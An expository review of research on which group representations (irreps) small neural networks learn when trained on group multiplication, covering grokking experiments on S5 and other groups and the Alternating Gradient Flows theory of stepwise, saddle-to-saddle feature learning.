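A representation is faithful if it assigns a different matrix to every group element. This is equivalent to assigning the identity matrix only to the identity element, because ρ(g) = ρ(h) exactly when ρ(gh⁻¹) is the identity matrix. The elements that a representation maps to the identity matrix form its kernel, and the larger the kernel, the fewer elements the representation can distinguish.

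The sign of a reordering is 1 if it consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if it consists of an odd number. The kernel of the sign irrep in $S_5$ is therefore the 60 even reorderings. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) shows that a network that receives only the signs of its two inputs can identify which half of the group contains the answer, but the 60 elements in that half are all equally likely. Such a network can get at most 1/60 of all the input pairs right, regardless of its depth or training time. When Jeong and colleagues removed every faithful irrep from the embeddings and output weights, all ten networks got exactly 149 of the 8,640 unseen pairs right, or 1.7%.

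Halving the number of candidates still lowers the loss from log 120, about 4.79, to log 60, about 4.09, and it takes only a few neurons because the network has to multiply single numbers instead of matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues varied the width of the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons, even the networks that never generalised learned the sign irrep early.

Sign also remains useful after the network has found a faithful irrep. With the standard irrep, the closest wrong answers differ from the right one by a single swap, so they have the opposite sign. Adding half the sign character to the standard character raises the right answer's lead from 2 to 3. This fits the removal experiments, in which the network was more confident with sign than without it.

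Irreps that are unfaithful separately can be faithful together. On a six-hour clock, frequency 2 has the value 1 at hours 0 and 3, and frequency 3 has it at hours 0, 2 and 4, so only hour 0 has the value 1 at both frequencies. This doesn't arise in $S_5$ because every irrep of dimension greater than one is faithful, as Wu and colleagues note. Faithfulness explains why a network can't stop after learning the sign irrep, but not which of the other five irreps it adds.

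### The hypothesis that networks learn the smallest irreps

Chughtai and colleagues had expected an irrep's dimension to determine whether networks learn it. They measured an irrep's complexity by the number of directions it takes up in a list of weights, which is the square of its dimension. The smallest irreps that can solve the task are the two four-dimensional ones, so they predicted that networks would learn nothing larger and that which of the two a network learned would be arbitrary.

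Both predictions failed. Networks commonly learned five-dimensional irreps, and they learned standard more often than standard times sign. The second result is odd because standard times sign performs better for the same total size of weights. Its advantage may come from its characters, which give the closest wrong answers a score of 1 instead of 2, so the right answer leads by 3.

One possible reason for the imbalance, which nobody seems to have tested, is that networks have usually already learned the sign irrep. Sign raises the lead of standard to 3 but doesn't change the lead of standard times sign, so the two irreps can give the same lead when combined with sign. The lead of standard times sign stays the same because half of its closest wrong answers differ from the right answer by a cycle of three objects, and so have the same sign as the right answer.

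Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the number of neurons each irrep needs, which is four times as high for standard times sign. This number probably matters, but it can't be a hard limit, because the 128-neuron networks learned the five-dimensional irrep that needs 144 neurons about as often as they learned standard times sign. Chughtai and colleagues also saw no noticeable effect of network size on which irreps appeared.

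They rejected a strict rule but still saw a probabilistic trend, in which larger irreps were less common and the largest never appeared. They also doubted that dimension is the right measure of simplicity. Training with weight decay balances performance against the size of the weights, and an irrep with more matrix entries may perform better for the same total weight. The leads in the table are consistent with this, since they grow from 2 or 3 in four dimensions to 5 in six.

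### Other non-commutative groups

The same researchers also trained four networks on each of several other groups and listed the irreps in the order in which each network learned them. Replacing the names with dimensions gives the following sequences for the two-layer networks:

| Group | Dimensions of the non-trivial irreps | Order in each of the four runs |
|---|---|---|
| $S_5$ | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 1-4-4-5; 1-4; 1-4-5; 1-4 |
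| $S_6$ | 1, 5 (four times), 9, 9, 10, 10, 16 | 5-5-5-5; 1-5-5; 1-5-5-5-5; 1-5-5-5 |
| $A_5$ | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 4-3-3; 4-3-3; 3-5-4; 5-3-4-3 |

The results for $S_5$ and $S_6$ appear to favour small irreps. In $S_6$, no network learned an irrep with more than five dimensions, although half of the non-trivial irreps are larger. $A_5$ is a cleaner test of learning order because it has no sign irrep and all its non-trivial irreps are faithful. None of the four $A_5$ runs learned irreps in order of dimension.

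Counting vectors in ρ-sets predicts the learning order a little better. In $A_5$, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the four-dimensional irrep, six for the five-dimensional one and twelve for each three-dimensional one. Three of the four runs learned the four- or five-dimensional irrep first, as this measure predicts, but the other learned a three-dimensional one first. Four runs are too few to choose between the two measures.

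Even sign appears early less consistently outside the reorderings. In eight runs on $D_{59}$ and $D_{61}$, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the network learned sign first in four runs, later in three (once as late as eighth), and never in one. Marchetti and colleagues did observe sign before the two-dimensional irrep in $D_3$, as their theory predicts, but they started from very small weights.

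### How many irreps a network learns

The number of irreps also varies with the seed, and it varies much more with the architecture. Chughtai and colleagues compared their two-layer networks, which are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with one-layer transformers. These are the lowest and highest numbers over four seeds, counting real irreps:

| Group | Non-trivial irreps available | MLP | Transformer |
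|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | 56 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| $C_{118}$ | 59 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| $D_{59}$ | 30 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| $D_{61}$ | 31 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| $S_5$ | 6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| $S_6$ | 10 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| $A_5$ | 4 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

The transformers had 512 hidden neurons and the MLPs had 128, so limited capacity doesn't explain the transformers' lower numbers. Chughtai and colleagues found the result surprising and didn't explain it.

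The low threshold probably exaggerates the gap for the cyclic groups. One MLP trained on $C_{118}$ learned twelve frequencies, of which the first six were 31, 49, 1, 12, 22 and 45. The other six are the doubles of these (31 doubled is 62, which forms a pair with 56). Clipping a wave with ReLU produces a weaker wave at twice the frequency, so the last six may be by-products rather than separate solutions. For the reorderings, however, the threshold can't explain some of the differences. On $S_5$, two of the four transformers learned sign and standard times sign, but not the standard irrep. On $S_6$, all four transformers learned the same five-dimensional irrep, which wasn't the standard one.

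### Is the choice arbitrary?

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. All their networks drew on the same family of features, the group's irreps, but networks with the same architecture and training data differed in which irreps they learned, how many, and in what order. For example, one $S_6$ network learned standard times sign before another five-dimensional irrep, while a second network learned them in the opposite order. In the published paper's abstract, Chughtai and colleagues call both the circuits and the order in which they develop arbitrary.

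"Arbitrary" is too strong for MLPs trained on $S_5$, where most of the variation is in what a network adds to sign and standard. The larger set of runs by Stander and colleagues on $S_5$ and $S_6$ also shows this common core. Every network had at least two sign neurons and at least a few neurons for the cosets that belong to the standard irrep. Beyond that, many networks used a mixture of other subgroups, some of them with only one or two neurons. (Chughtai and colleagues list one $S_6$ MLP without sign. They measured output scores, whereas Stander and colleagues classified individual neurons, which may account for the difference.)

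Few researchers have repeated the count on other non-commutative groups. Most of the evidence on the order in which networks learn the representations of $A_5$ and the larger dihedral groups still comes from the four runs per architecture described above.

In the most detailed recent replication, Jeong and colleagues trained 20 MLPs on $S_5$ and measured each irrep's share of the structured part of the output, meaning the part that irreps account for. At step 10,000, long after the networks had memorised the training examples, sign made up 96% of that part. The standard irrep overtook sign only near the end of the delay before generalisation, which came at a median of 64,050 steps. The standard irrep grew while sign stayed about the same size, so the networks added to the sign component instead of replacing it.

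A four-dimensional irrep can be learned quickly. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the 16 directions of a single four-dimensional irrep, the median network generalised after 150 steps. They think ordinary training takes so long because the network has to find those directions among the 120 available.

They also found more regularity than Chughtai and colleagues' word "arbitrary" suggests. By their theory, standard and standard times sign are tied as the smallest irreps that can solve the task, yet standard won in all 20 runs, even when the other was slightly stronger at the start. They don't know why. A random start puts about 13.3% of the embeddings' squared size in each of the two. When they raised the share for standard times sign to 15%, that irrep won in three runs out of ten, and at 18% it won in all ten. A modest change in the starting weights can therefore reverse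 the usual outcome. In He and colleagues' theory, the random start has a larger role and determines which irrep each neuron ends up with.

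## Why does a network trained from small weights learn one feature at a time?

The $S_5$ networks in the previous section often trained for thousands of epochs between learning one irrep and the next. When the starting weights are very small, this pattern becomes much more regular. The loss alternates between long periods where it is almost constant and sharp drops, so its graph looks like a staircase. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti et al., 2025) offers a theory of these staircases for two-layer networks. The theory predicts which feature the network will learn next and how far the loss will fall, and it gives a minimum time before each drop.

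Alternating Gradient Flows (AGF) approximates gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It divides a network's neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still near zero and hardly affect the output, and active ones, whose weights have grown enough to shape it. All neurons start dormant. During a plateau in the loss, each dormant neuron changes independently while the active neurons stay fixed. During a drop in the loss, a newly active neuron grows quickly and the active neurons adjust until they reach a new equilibrium.

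### What a dormant neuron responds to

The residual is the part of the target that the active neurons have not yet produced:

$$R(x)=y(x)-f_{\text{active}}(x),$$

where y(x) is the correct output for input x. The loss is half the average squared length of the residual. Suppose we add the output f(x; θ) of one more neuron, where θ stands for all of that neuron's weights. Expanding the square shows how much the loss changes:

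$$\Delta\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E_x\langle f(x;\theta),R(x)\rangle+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\|f(x;\theta)\|^2 .$$

Here $\mathbb E_x$ is the average over inputs, and the angle brackets are a dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results). The average in the first term is the neuron's utility,

$$\mathcal U(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\langle f(x;\theta),R(x)\rangle .$$

Utility is high if the neuron's output tends to point in the same direction as the remaining error.

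Only the utility term matters for a dormant neuron. The neurons in the modular-addition networks square a weighted sum of their inputs and multiply the result by output weights, so a neuron's output scales with the cube of the size of its weights. If all its weights are a thousandth of full size, its output and utility are a billionth of their full values, but the squared term shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁸. Gradient descent on the loss therefore moves a dormant neuron in the direction that raises its utility fastest.

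The same arithmetic explains why dormant neurons barely affect one another. Neurons interact during training only through the residual. Eighteen dormant neurons of this size together change the residual by at most about 18 billionths of what one full-size neuron could, so each moves almost exactly as it would without the others.

### Turning is faster than growing

A neuron's weights $\theta$ have a size, $\|\theta\|$, and a direction, $\bar\theta=\theta/\|\theta\|$. The direction determines which feature the neuron computes, and the size determines how strongly. For a fixed direction, the utility is proportional to $\|\theta\|^\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is 3 for the squaring neurons and 2 for a neuron with no activation function.

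The gradient of the utility is then proportional to $\|\theta\|^{\kappa-1}$, and this sets the speed at which the weights move. Movement along the neuron's current direction changes its size. Movement at right angles turns it, and the same sideways step turns a short arrow through a larger angle than a long one, so the rate of turning has one factor of ‖θ‖ fewer. Kunin and colleagues write this as

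$$\frac{d\|\theta\|}{dt}=\eta\,\kappa\,\|\theta\|^{\kappa-1}\,\mathcal U(\bar\theta),\qquad \frac{d\bar\theta}{dt}=\eta\,\|\theta\|^{\kappa-2}\,P\,\nabla\mathcal U(\bar\theta),$$

where η is the learning rate and P keeps only the sideways part of the gradient.

A squaring neuron of size 0.001 turns at a rate proportional to 0.001 and grows at a rate proportional to 0.000001. Relative to its size, it therefore grows about as fast as it turns. But it has to turn through half a circle at most, whereas it has to grow a thousandfold before it noticeably affects the output. By then it points almost exactly in a direction where utility has a local maximum.

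The share of its wait that a neuron spends turning depends on κ. When κ is 2, this share approaches zero as the starting weights get smaller, so we can treat the turn as instantaneous. Kunin and colleagues show that this doesn't happen when κ is larger. A squaring neuron, for example, spends a fixed share of its wait turning, however small its starting weights are, which makes exact times harder to calculate for modular addition.

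### When a neuron activates

In AGF, a neuron becomes active when its size reaches 1. To find that moment, Kunin and colleagues add up its utility over time. The accumulated utility is

$$S(t)=\int_0^t\kappa\,\mathcal U(\bar\theta(s))\,ds .$$

For a squaring neuron, the growth equation has the solution

$$\frac{1}{\|\theta(t)\|}=\frac{1}{\|\theta(0)\|}-\eta\,S(t).$$

A neuron that starts at size ‖θ‖ = 0.001 has 1/‖θ‖ = 1,000. It activates when 1/‖θ‖ has fallen to 1, which takes an accumulated utility of 999/η. If κ is 2, the neuron's size grows exponentially, and it needs an accumulated utility of only log(1,000)/η, or about 6.9/η.

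Once a squaring neuron has finished turning, 1/‖θ‖ falls at a constant rate. For one that points in the right direction from the start, this gives the following history:

| Share of the wait that has passed | Size | Output relative to size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.000000008 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.0008 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Almost all of the neuron's effect on the output comes in the last hundredth of the wait, so the loss curve has flat stretches and steep drops.

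It also explains why features arrive separately even when their utilities differ only moderately. Suppose that two neurons start at size 0.001 and have each settled on a feature, and that the first neuron's feature has eight times the utility of the second's. When the first neuron activates, the second is only an eighth of the way through the time it needs to activate, and it has grown by only about 14%.

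A neuron can also get ahead by starting larger. One that starts at twice the size needs about half the accumulated utility, so a neuron with one-eighth of another's utility would have to start about eight times larger to make up the difference. Neurons with many random weights rarely differ that much in starting size. With 60 weights each, as in the modular-addition example below, their starting sizes typically differ by around 10%.

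Making all the starting weights ten times smaller makes the wait for a squaring neuron about ten times longer. In the limit of zero starting weights, the network would never leave its first plateau. Kunin and colleagues therefore raise the learning rate as the weights shrink, which keeps the waits finite and makes the drops in loss instantaneous in the limit.

### What activation changes

A neuron of size 1 contributes enough to the output to change the residual, so the active neurons start to move again. They adjust together until no small change to their own weights would lower the loss further. The loss falls because the new neuron grew in a direction of positive utility. In the formula for Δℒ, the utility term dominates until the neuron is large enough for the squared term to limit further growth.

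The network is then on its next plateau, near a saddle point of the loss. The gradient is zero at a saddle point, as at a minimum, but the loss still falls in some directions. The active neurons have reached a balance, and the dormant ones receive almost no gradient because their weights are so small. Each way of dividing the neurons into dormant and active can have its own saddle points, and 18 neurons allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 divisions, but training passes close to only a few of these saddle points. Researchers often call the process saddle-to-saddle dynamics because training moves from the neighborhood of one saddle point to that of another.

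The active neurons have removed part of the error, so the utility of the feature they learned has fallen. Dormant neurons that were turning towards that feature then turn towards another. They keep the size they have reached, so the wait for the next feature doesn't begin from the original starting weights. Active neurons can become dormant again if the adjustment takes their weights back close to zero.

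### Three waves on a twenty-hour clock

Kunin and colleagues apply this to addition modulo p with a more general encoding than one-hot. They choose a list x of p numbers and represent the number a by the same list rotated by a places. The network receives the lists for a and b and must produce x rotated by a + b places. If x contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, this is the usual one-hot task. They subtract the average from the data, which removes frequency 0. They train on all p² pairs of inputs, so there are no unseen examples and the drops in this staircase are not grokking.

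In their example, p is 20 and the network has 18 neurons. The Fourier coefficients of x are 10 at frequency 1, 5 at frequency 3 and 2.5 at frequency 5. The only other nonzero coefficients are at the partners of these frequencies (19, 17 and 15). A coefficient of strength |x̂| corresponds to a wave of height 2|x̂|/p, so x is a sum of three waves with heights 1, ½ and ¼.

Each neuron has input weights u and v and output weights w. For the inputs a and b, it produces

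$$\big(\langle u,x_a\rangle+\langle v,x_b\rangle\big)^2\,w,$$

where $x_a$ is x rotated by a places. Multiplying out the square gives one term that depends only on a, one that depends only on b, and the product $2\langle u,x_a\rangle\langle v,x_b\rangle$. The terms that depend on a single input contribute nothing to the utility, since neither a nor b alone gives any information about a + b. What is left involves one dot product with a rotated copy of x for each of the lists u, v and w, and each dot product contributes one factor of the encoding's strength. If the phases of the three lists fit together as well as possible, the utility is

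$$\mathcal U=\frac{4}{p^3}\sum_{k}|\hat x[k]|^3\,|\hat u[k]|\,|\hat v[k]|\,|\hat w[k]|,$$

where the sum includes one frequency from each pair.

Under this formula, a neuron gets more utility by specialising in one frequency. Suppose two frequencies are equally strong in the encoding. A neuron that divides its squared size equally between them gets 2 × (½)^{3/2}, or about 71%, of the utility it would get by using one of them alone. If the frequencies differ in strength, the best choice is the strongest one, and the cube amplifies its advantage.

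Theorem 5.1 of Kunin and colleagues makes this exact. The neurons with the highest utility have cosine waves of equal height for u, v and w, all at the strongest frequency in the encoding. The phases of u and v must add up to the phase of w plus that of the encoding. The utility of such a neuron, at size 1, is

$$\mathcal U^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27p^3}}\;|\hat x|^3 .$$

The theorem's further claim that there are no other local maxima is wrong, because a neuron with all its weight on a weaker frequency loses utility if a little of that weight moves to the strongest one.

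One neuron can't learn a wave alone, because squaring also produces unwanted terms that depend only on a or only on b. In the example, a single neuron at frequency 1 can lower the loss by at most about 0.56, a ninth of the reduction from learning that wave perfectly. Eight-ninths of the wave remains in the residual, so other neurons at frequency 1 still have much higher utility than neurons at frequency 3 and should activate first.

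Instead of following these neurons one by one, Kunin and colleagues assume that a group of neurons at the same frequency activates together. They prove that the group stays at that frequency while it minimises the loss. By Theorem 5.2, the group can lower the loss by at most |x̂|²/p, and six neurons are enough to reach this maximum. Their unwanted terms then cancel, and together they output exactly the encoding's wave at that frequency, rotated by a + b places. Eighteen neurons are therefore enough for all three frequencies.

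The output weights of neurons at different frequencies are orthogonal, so a group that activates later doesn't disturb what earlier groups have learned. Each group removes one wave from the residual. The theorem about the best direction then applies to the remaining frequencies, and the network learns them in order from the largest coefficient to the smallest.

Before training, the loss is half the sum of the squares in x, which is (10² + 5² + 2.5²)/20 = 6.56. Learning frequency 1 removes 10²/20 = 5, frequency 3 removes 5²/20 = 1.25, and frequency 5 removes the remaining 0.31.

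The theory also gives a minimum for each wait. If the largest dormant neuron has size μ at the beginning of a plateau, 1/‖θ‖ has to fall from 1/μ to 1, and it can't fall faster than 3η𝒰\* per unit of time. The wait is therefore at least

$$\frac{1/\mu-1}{3\,\eta\,\mathcal U^*}.$$

𝒰\* is proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes this minimum eight times longer. The last column of the table shows the minimum for μ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 1.

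| Frequency | Coefficient | Loss before | Loss after | Highest utility | Minimum wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 3.04 | 109 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 875 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.048 | 7,004 |

Each time the coefficient halves, the drop in the loss shrinks to a quarter and the minimum wait becomes eight times longer, so weak features produce long, shallow steps. The actual waits can be longer than those in the last column because neurons need time to turn. They can also be shorter, because dormant neurons keep the growth from earlier plateaus and may start the second and third waits at sizes above 0.001.

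When Kunin and colleagues trained this network, it learned frequencies 1, 3 and 5 in that order. Its output became a more accurate reconstruction of x at each stage. At the end, the neurons fell into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group, as the cancellation of unwanted terms requires. (Their proof is written for odd p. An even p adds one frequency without a partner, which is frequency 10 here, but the encoding contains none of it.)

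In the standard benchmark of addition modulo 113, one-hot inputs make all non-zero frequencies equally strong, so the ordering theorem doesn't predict which a network will learn first.

### How much of this is proved

The theorems about modular addition are exact statements about the utility and the loss. They describe a real training run only if gradient flow behaves as AGF assumes, and Kunin and colleagues have proved this for just one type of network.

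That type is the diagonal linear network, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each coefficient in the sum is the product of two trainable weights and acts as a neuron with κ = 2. Because the coefficient is a product, it grows very slowly while both weights are near zero, which produces the plateaus. Pesme and Flammarion (2023) had already derived the exact sequence of plateaus and jump times for gradient flow in this network as the starting weights go to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF gives the same sequence in that limit. Their proof covers coefficients that become dormant again, which must happen before a coefficient can change sign.

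For other networks, the match between AGF and gradient flow is a conjecture. As evidence, AGF reproduces staircases that other researchers had derived for fully connected linear networks and for a simple linear transformer. But Kunin and colleagues warn that the conjecture may fail in more general settings. It is also hard to test, because an experiment would have to bring both the starting weights and the learning rate towards zero.

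AGF is a weaker approximation in wider networks. Kunin and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks of different widths on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, starting from extremely small weights. In narrow networks, the loss fell in steps and AGF closely matched the drops. In wider networks, many neurons activated in quick succession, so the drops overlapped and the steps became what Kunin and colleagues call a slide. Features may therefore still be learned one after another when the loss falls smoothly, but the theory is much harder to check. Some two-layer networks also have plateaus that end when many neurons change their behaviour together, which AGF doesn't capture.

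The setting also differs from the $S_5$ experiments, which used ReLU neurons, weight decay, a loss based on probabilities and only part of the multiplication table. AGF gives a plausible reason for irreps to appear one at a time in those networks, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

Marchetti and colleagues later extended the analysis of modular addition to every finite group and to products of any fixed number of elements. Irreps take the place of frequencies. A dormant neuron has the highest utility when its weights belong to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate), and after a set of such neurons has activated, that irrep disappears from the residual. The extension still assumes very small starting weights, squared error and simultaneous activation. It also assumes that active neurons stay with their irrep, which they observe in experiments but don't prove for groups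 in general.

The activation function in this extension is a polynomial whose degree equals the number of elements in the product. Marchetti and colleagues argue that smooth activation functions that aren't polynomials produce similar product terms when the inputs are close to zero. This argument doesn't cover ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero.

They also calculate how many neurons a network needs to learn every feature. For a cyclic group of odd order and a product of k elements, it needs (k + 1)2^{k−1} neurons per pair of frequencies. That is six neurons for two elements, as in the earlier theorem, 16 for three and 96 for five. Marchetti and colleagues compared this formula with 2,205 training runs covering 21 group sizes, 21 widths and five sequence lengths, and found that the width needed for near-perfect learning grew as predicted. Networks somewhat below the required width could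 still perform well by finding partial solutions, but their training was often unstable.

Depth is a larger obstacle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results on saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks trained on specific data. It also mentions a result for a broader class of networks, but only for the first saddle point they reach after their weights leave the neighbourhood of zero. Analysing the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, was still an open problem. Marchetti and colleagues also call a theory of this kind for recurrent and deep networks a major open challenge. They found that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, learned irreps one by one when trained on pairs of clocks. This suggests that stepwise learning also occurs outside two-layer networks, although nobody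 has derived it for recurrent networks.

For groups with irreps of different dimensions, the order of learning in the utility calculation depends on an irrep's dimension as well as its strength in the encoding.

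## Why would maximising utility favour smaller representations?

A one-hot encoding contains every irrep at the same strength, so dimension, rather than strength, can determine which one a network learns first. Marchetti and colleagues prove that a neuron of a given size can reach a higher utility with a lower-dimensional irrep than with an equally strong higher-dimensional one. Their result covers networks that multiply k group elements at once, and the advantage grows with k.

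Their Theorem 4.1 ranks the irreps that a network has not yet learned by the score

$$\text{score}(\rho)=\frac{\|\hat x[\rho]\|_{\text{op}}^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\,n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}} .$$

Here $n_\rho$ is the dimension of the irrep, and $C_\rho$ is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 otherwise. The numerator contains the operator norm of the encoding's Fourier coefficient, which is the largest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector. For a one-dimensional irrep, this norm is the coefficient's absolute value. A dormant neuron's utility is highest when all its weights belong to the irrep with the highest score and that irrep's complex conjugate.

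The score leaves out a constant that is the same for every irrep. For a neuron of size 1, the highest utility is

$$\mathcal U^*=\frac{k!}{\big((k+1)\,|G|\big)^{(k+1)/2}}\times\text{score}(\rho_*),$$

where |G| is the number of group elements and $\rho_*$ is the irrep with the highest score. With k = 2, C = 2 and n = 1, this is the formula that Kunin and colleagues found for modular addition.

In cyclic, dihedral and permutation groups, $C_\rho n_\rho$ is the irrep's dimension in real matrices, so the penalty depends on the real dimension even though the theorem uses complex matrices. On a clock with an odd number of hours, all non-trivial irreps have the same penalty. If the number is even, the irrep that alternates between 1 and −1 has a √2-fold advantage over the others when k = 2. One of the MLPs that Chughtai and colleagues trained on $C_{118}$ learned twelve frequencies but not that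 one, though a single run in a different training setup is weak evidence against the prediction.

### Where the penalty comes from

With one-hot inputs, k = 2 and a squaring activation, a neuron has two lists of input weights, u and v, and a list of output weights, w. If the lists contain none of the trivial irrep, the neuron's utility is twice the average of u(a)v(b)w(ab) over all pairs of inputs (a, b). When the squares of all its weights must add up to 1, utility is highest if the squares in each list add up to ⅓.

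For the sign irrep of D3, every entry is then 0.236 or −0.236. Because sign(a) × sign(b) = sign(ab), the product u(a)v(b)w(ab) equals 0.236³, or 0.0131, for all 36 pairs (a, b).

A neuron for the two-dimensional irrep can't do as well. Each entry can be the cosine of the angle between a chosen corner of the triangle and the place where the operation sends that corner. The entry is then 1 for the two operations that leave the corner fixed and −½ for the other four. If u, v and w all equal this list, the products are as follows.

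| Pairs of operations | Number of pairs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave the corner in place | 4 | 1 |
| Only one does | 16 | ¼ |
| Neither does, but their combination does | 8 | ¼ |
| Neither does, and nor does their combination | 8 | −⅛ |

The average is ¼. The squares in this list add up to 3, so every entry has to be divided by three, which divides the average by 27, to 0.0093. The sign neuron's utility is 1.41 times as high.

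The same reasoning works for a real irrep of any dimension n and for any number k of elements. The mean square of a matrix entry over the group is 1/n, so the neuron can scale up each list by √n and keep the same total size as with a one-dimensional irrep. It has k + 1 lists, so it gains a factor of $n^{(k+1)/2}$. But an entry of ρ(ab) is a sum of n products, and only one of them matches the entries that the neuron uses. Averaging over each input divides the result by n, or by $n^k$ altogether, which leaves a net factor of $n^{(1-k)/2}$.

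A neuron would lose exactly this much by dividing its squared size equally among n one-dimensional real irreps of equal strength. The comparison also explains the factor C. A real wave on a clock always contains a frequency and its conjugate, so even a neuron that uses only one frequency must divide its weights between two complex irreps.

For other encodings, the proof works with Fourier coefficients. An irrep's contribution to the utility is proportional to Cn times the trace of a product of matrices. The product contains k + 1 coefficients from the neuron's lists and k + 1 copies of the encoding's coefficient. Each copy can enlarge the result by at most a factor of its operator norm. The neuron's matrices contribute most when they are equally large, and each then has a size proportional to 1/√(Cn). Multiplying these limits gives the score, and Marchetti and colleagues show that a neuron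 can reach it with rank-one matrices that point in the direction the encoding stretches most.

A neuron therefore benefits only from the strongest direction within an irrep. Suppose the encoding of D3 has a coefficient of 1 at the sign irrep and the following matrix at the two-dimensional one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&0\\0&0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix's operator norm is 1.2, so at k = 2 its score is 1.2³/√2 = 1.22, which is higher than sign's. Changing both diagonal entries to 1 would make the matrix larger overall but lower the score to 0.71.

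Two other derivations give the same penalty for k = 2. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) assumes that the output layer first fits the training examples using random hidden neurons. The error signal then trains each hidden neuron to increase an energy function, which depends on how well the neuron's output correlates with the right answers. The peak of this energy for a given irrep is proportional to 1/(Cn). The energy is half the square of a correlation, while utility is a correlation, so the corresponding utility is proportional to 1/√(Cn). The second derivation, by He and colleagues, gives a ceiling with the same factor of 1/√(Cn) for networks trained on a loss based on probabilities. The penalty is therefore not specific to squared error, although all three derivations rely on squaring neurons.

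### Scores for one-hot inputs

With one-hot inputs, every non-trivial coefficient is an identity matrix, whose operator norm is 1. (Marchetti and colleagues subtract the average from the encoding, which removes only the trivial irrep.) The score is then just the penalty, which gives the following predictions for D3.

| Elements multiplied (k) | Score of sign | Score of the two-dimensional irrep | Lead of sign | Relative strength at which the order reverses |
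|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 | 2.83 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.26 |

The last column applies to encodings other than one-hot. At k = 2, the network should learn the two-dimensional irrep first if its coefficient is more than about 1.12 times the sign irrep's, because 1.12³ is about √2. Longer products make the dimension penalty steeper, but they also raise the coefficient to a higher power, so the threshold rises slowly and never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. An encoding with a ratio above √2 therefore reverses the order for products of any length.

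The irrep predicted to be learned first is also not the one that reduces the loss most. In D3, the loss begins at 0.417. Learning the sign irrep reduces it by 0.083, while learning the two-dimensional irrep reduces it by 0.333, four times as much. The sign irrep is still predicted to come first because training from small weights acts on neurons one at a time, and a single small neuron has more utility at the sign irrep.

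This contrast is greater in $S_5$. The table gives each irrep's score and its share of the initial loss.

| Irrep | Dimension | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 5 | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Standard | 4 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 13.4% |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 13.4% |
| Each of the two five-dimensional irreps | 5 | 0.447 | 0.040 | 21.0% |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 0.408 | 0.028 | 30.3% |

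These scores fit some of Chughtai and colleagues' 2023 results. Sign has twice the score of any other irrep at k = 2, and their networks consistently learned it first. The six-dimensional irrep has the lowest score, and none of their 50 networks learned it.

The fit is poorer in between. Standard and standard times sign have the same score, yet the networks learned standard more often. Theorem 4.1 assumes all the scores are different, so it can't explain this difference. The networks also learned each five-dimensional irrep about as often as standard times sign, although the five-dimensional irreps score 11% lower. The fit is worse for $A_5$. Its three-dimensional irreps have a score of 0.577, against 0.5 for the four-dimensional irrep and 0.447 for the five-dimensional one, but only one of the four MLP runs learned a three-dimensional irrep first.

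None of this tests the theorem directly, because the 2023 experiments used a different training setup. The seed counts also measure how often networks learned an irrep at all, whereas in the theory a wide enough network eventually learns every irrep that its encoding contains. For $S_5$ at k = 2, the construction of Marchetti and colleagues uses 7,140 neurons to do this, including 12 for sign and 2,592 for the six-dimensional irrep. Smaller circuits may also work, but a network of 128 neurons may still run out of neurons long before the end of the predicted sequence.

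Training on only part of the table may give small irreps a second advantage. Tian proves that the energy peaks for an irrep of dimension n survive, with high probability, if the number of training pairs is at least about n²M log M, where M is the size of the group. This bound is 36 times as large for the six-dimensional irrep of $S_5$ as for sign. It shows that this much data is enough, but not that large irreps fail with less. Tian's experiments on modular addition match the predicted growth with M, but they don't test the factor of n² because all the irreps there have dimension one.

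Some indirect evidence comes from ordinary training on a larger dihedral group, $D_{16}$. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examines how a network's units respond across the group shortly before the network generalises. On average, one-dimensional irreps held 49% of the power in these responses, compared with 15% in untrained networks, and in 12 of the 19 runs their share was higher than in any untrained network. In $S_5$, their share was only 10%, but they fill 2 of the group's 120 directions. Both figures describe one moment in training, so they show that small irreps were prominent early, but not which irreps came first.

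### Experiments with longer products

Marchetti and colleagues used D3 to test the effect of sequence length, with one-hot inputs and products of two, three, four and five elements. They tracked the power of the two non-trivial irreps during training. The delay between learning the sign irrep and learning the two-dimensional irrep grew with each added element, as the theory predicts.

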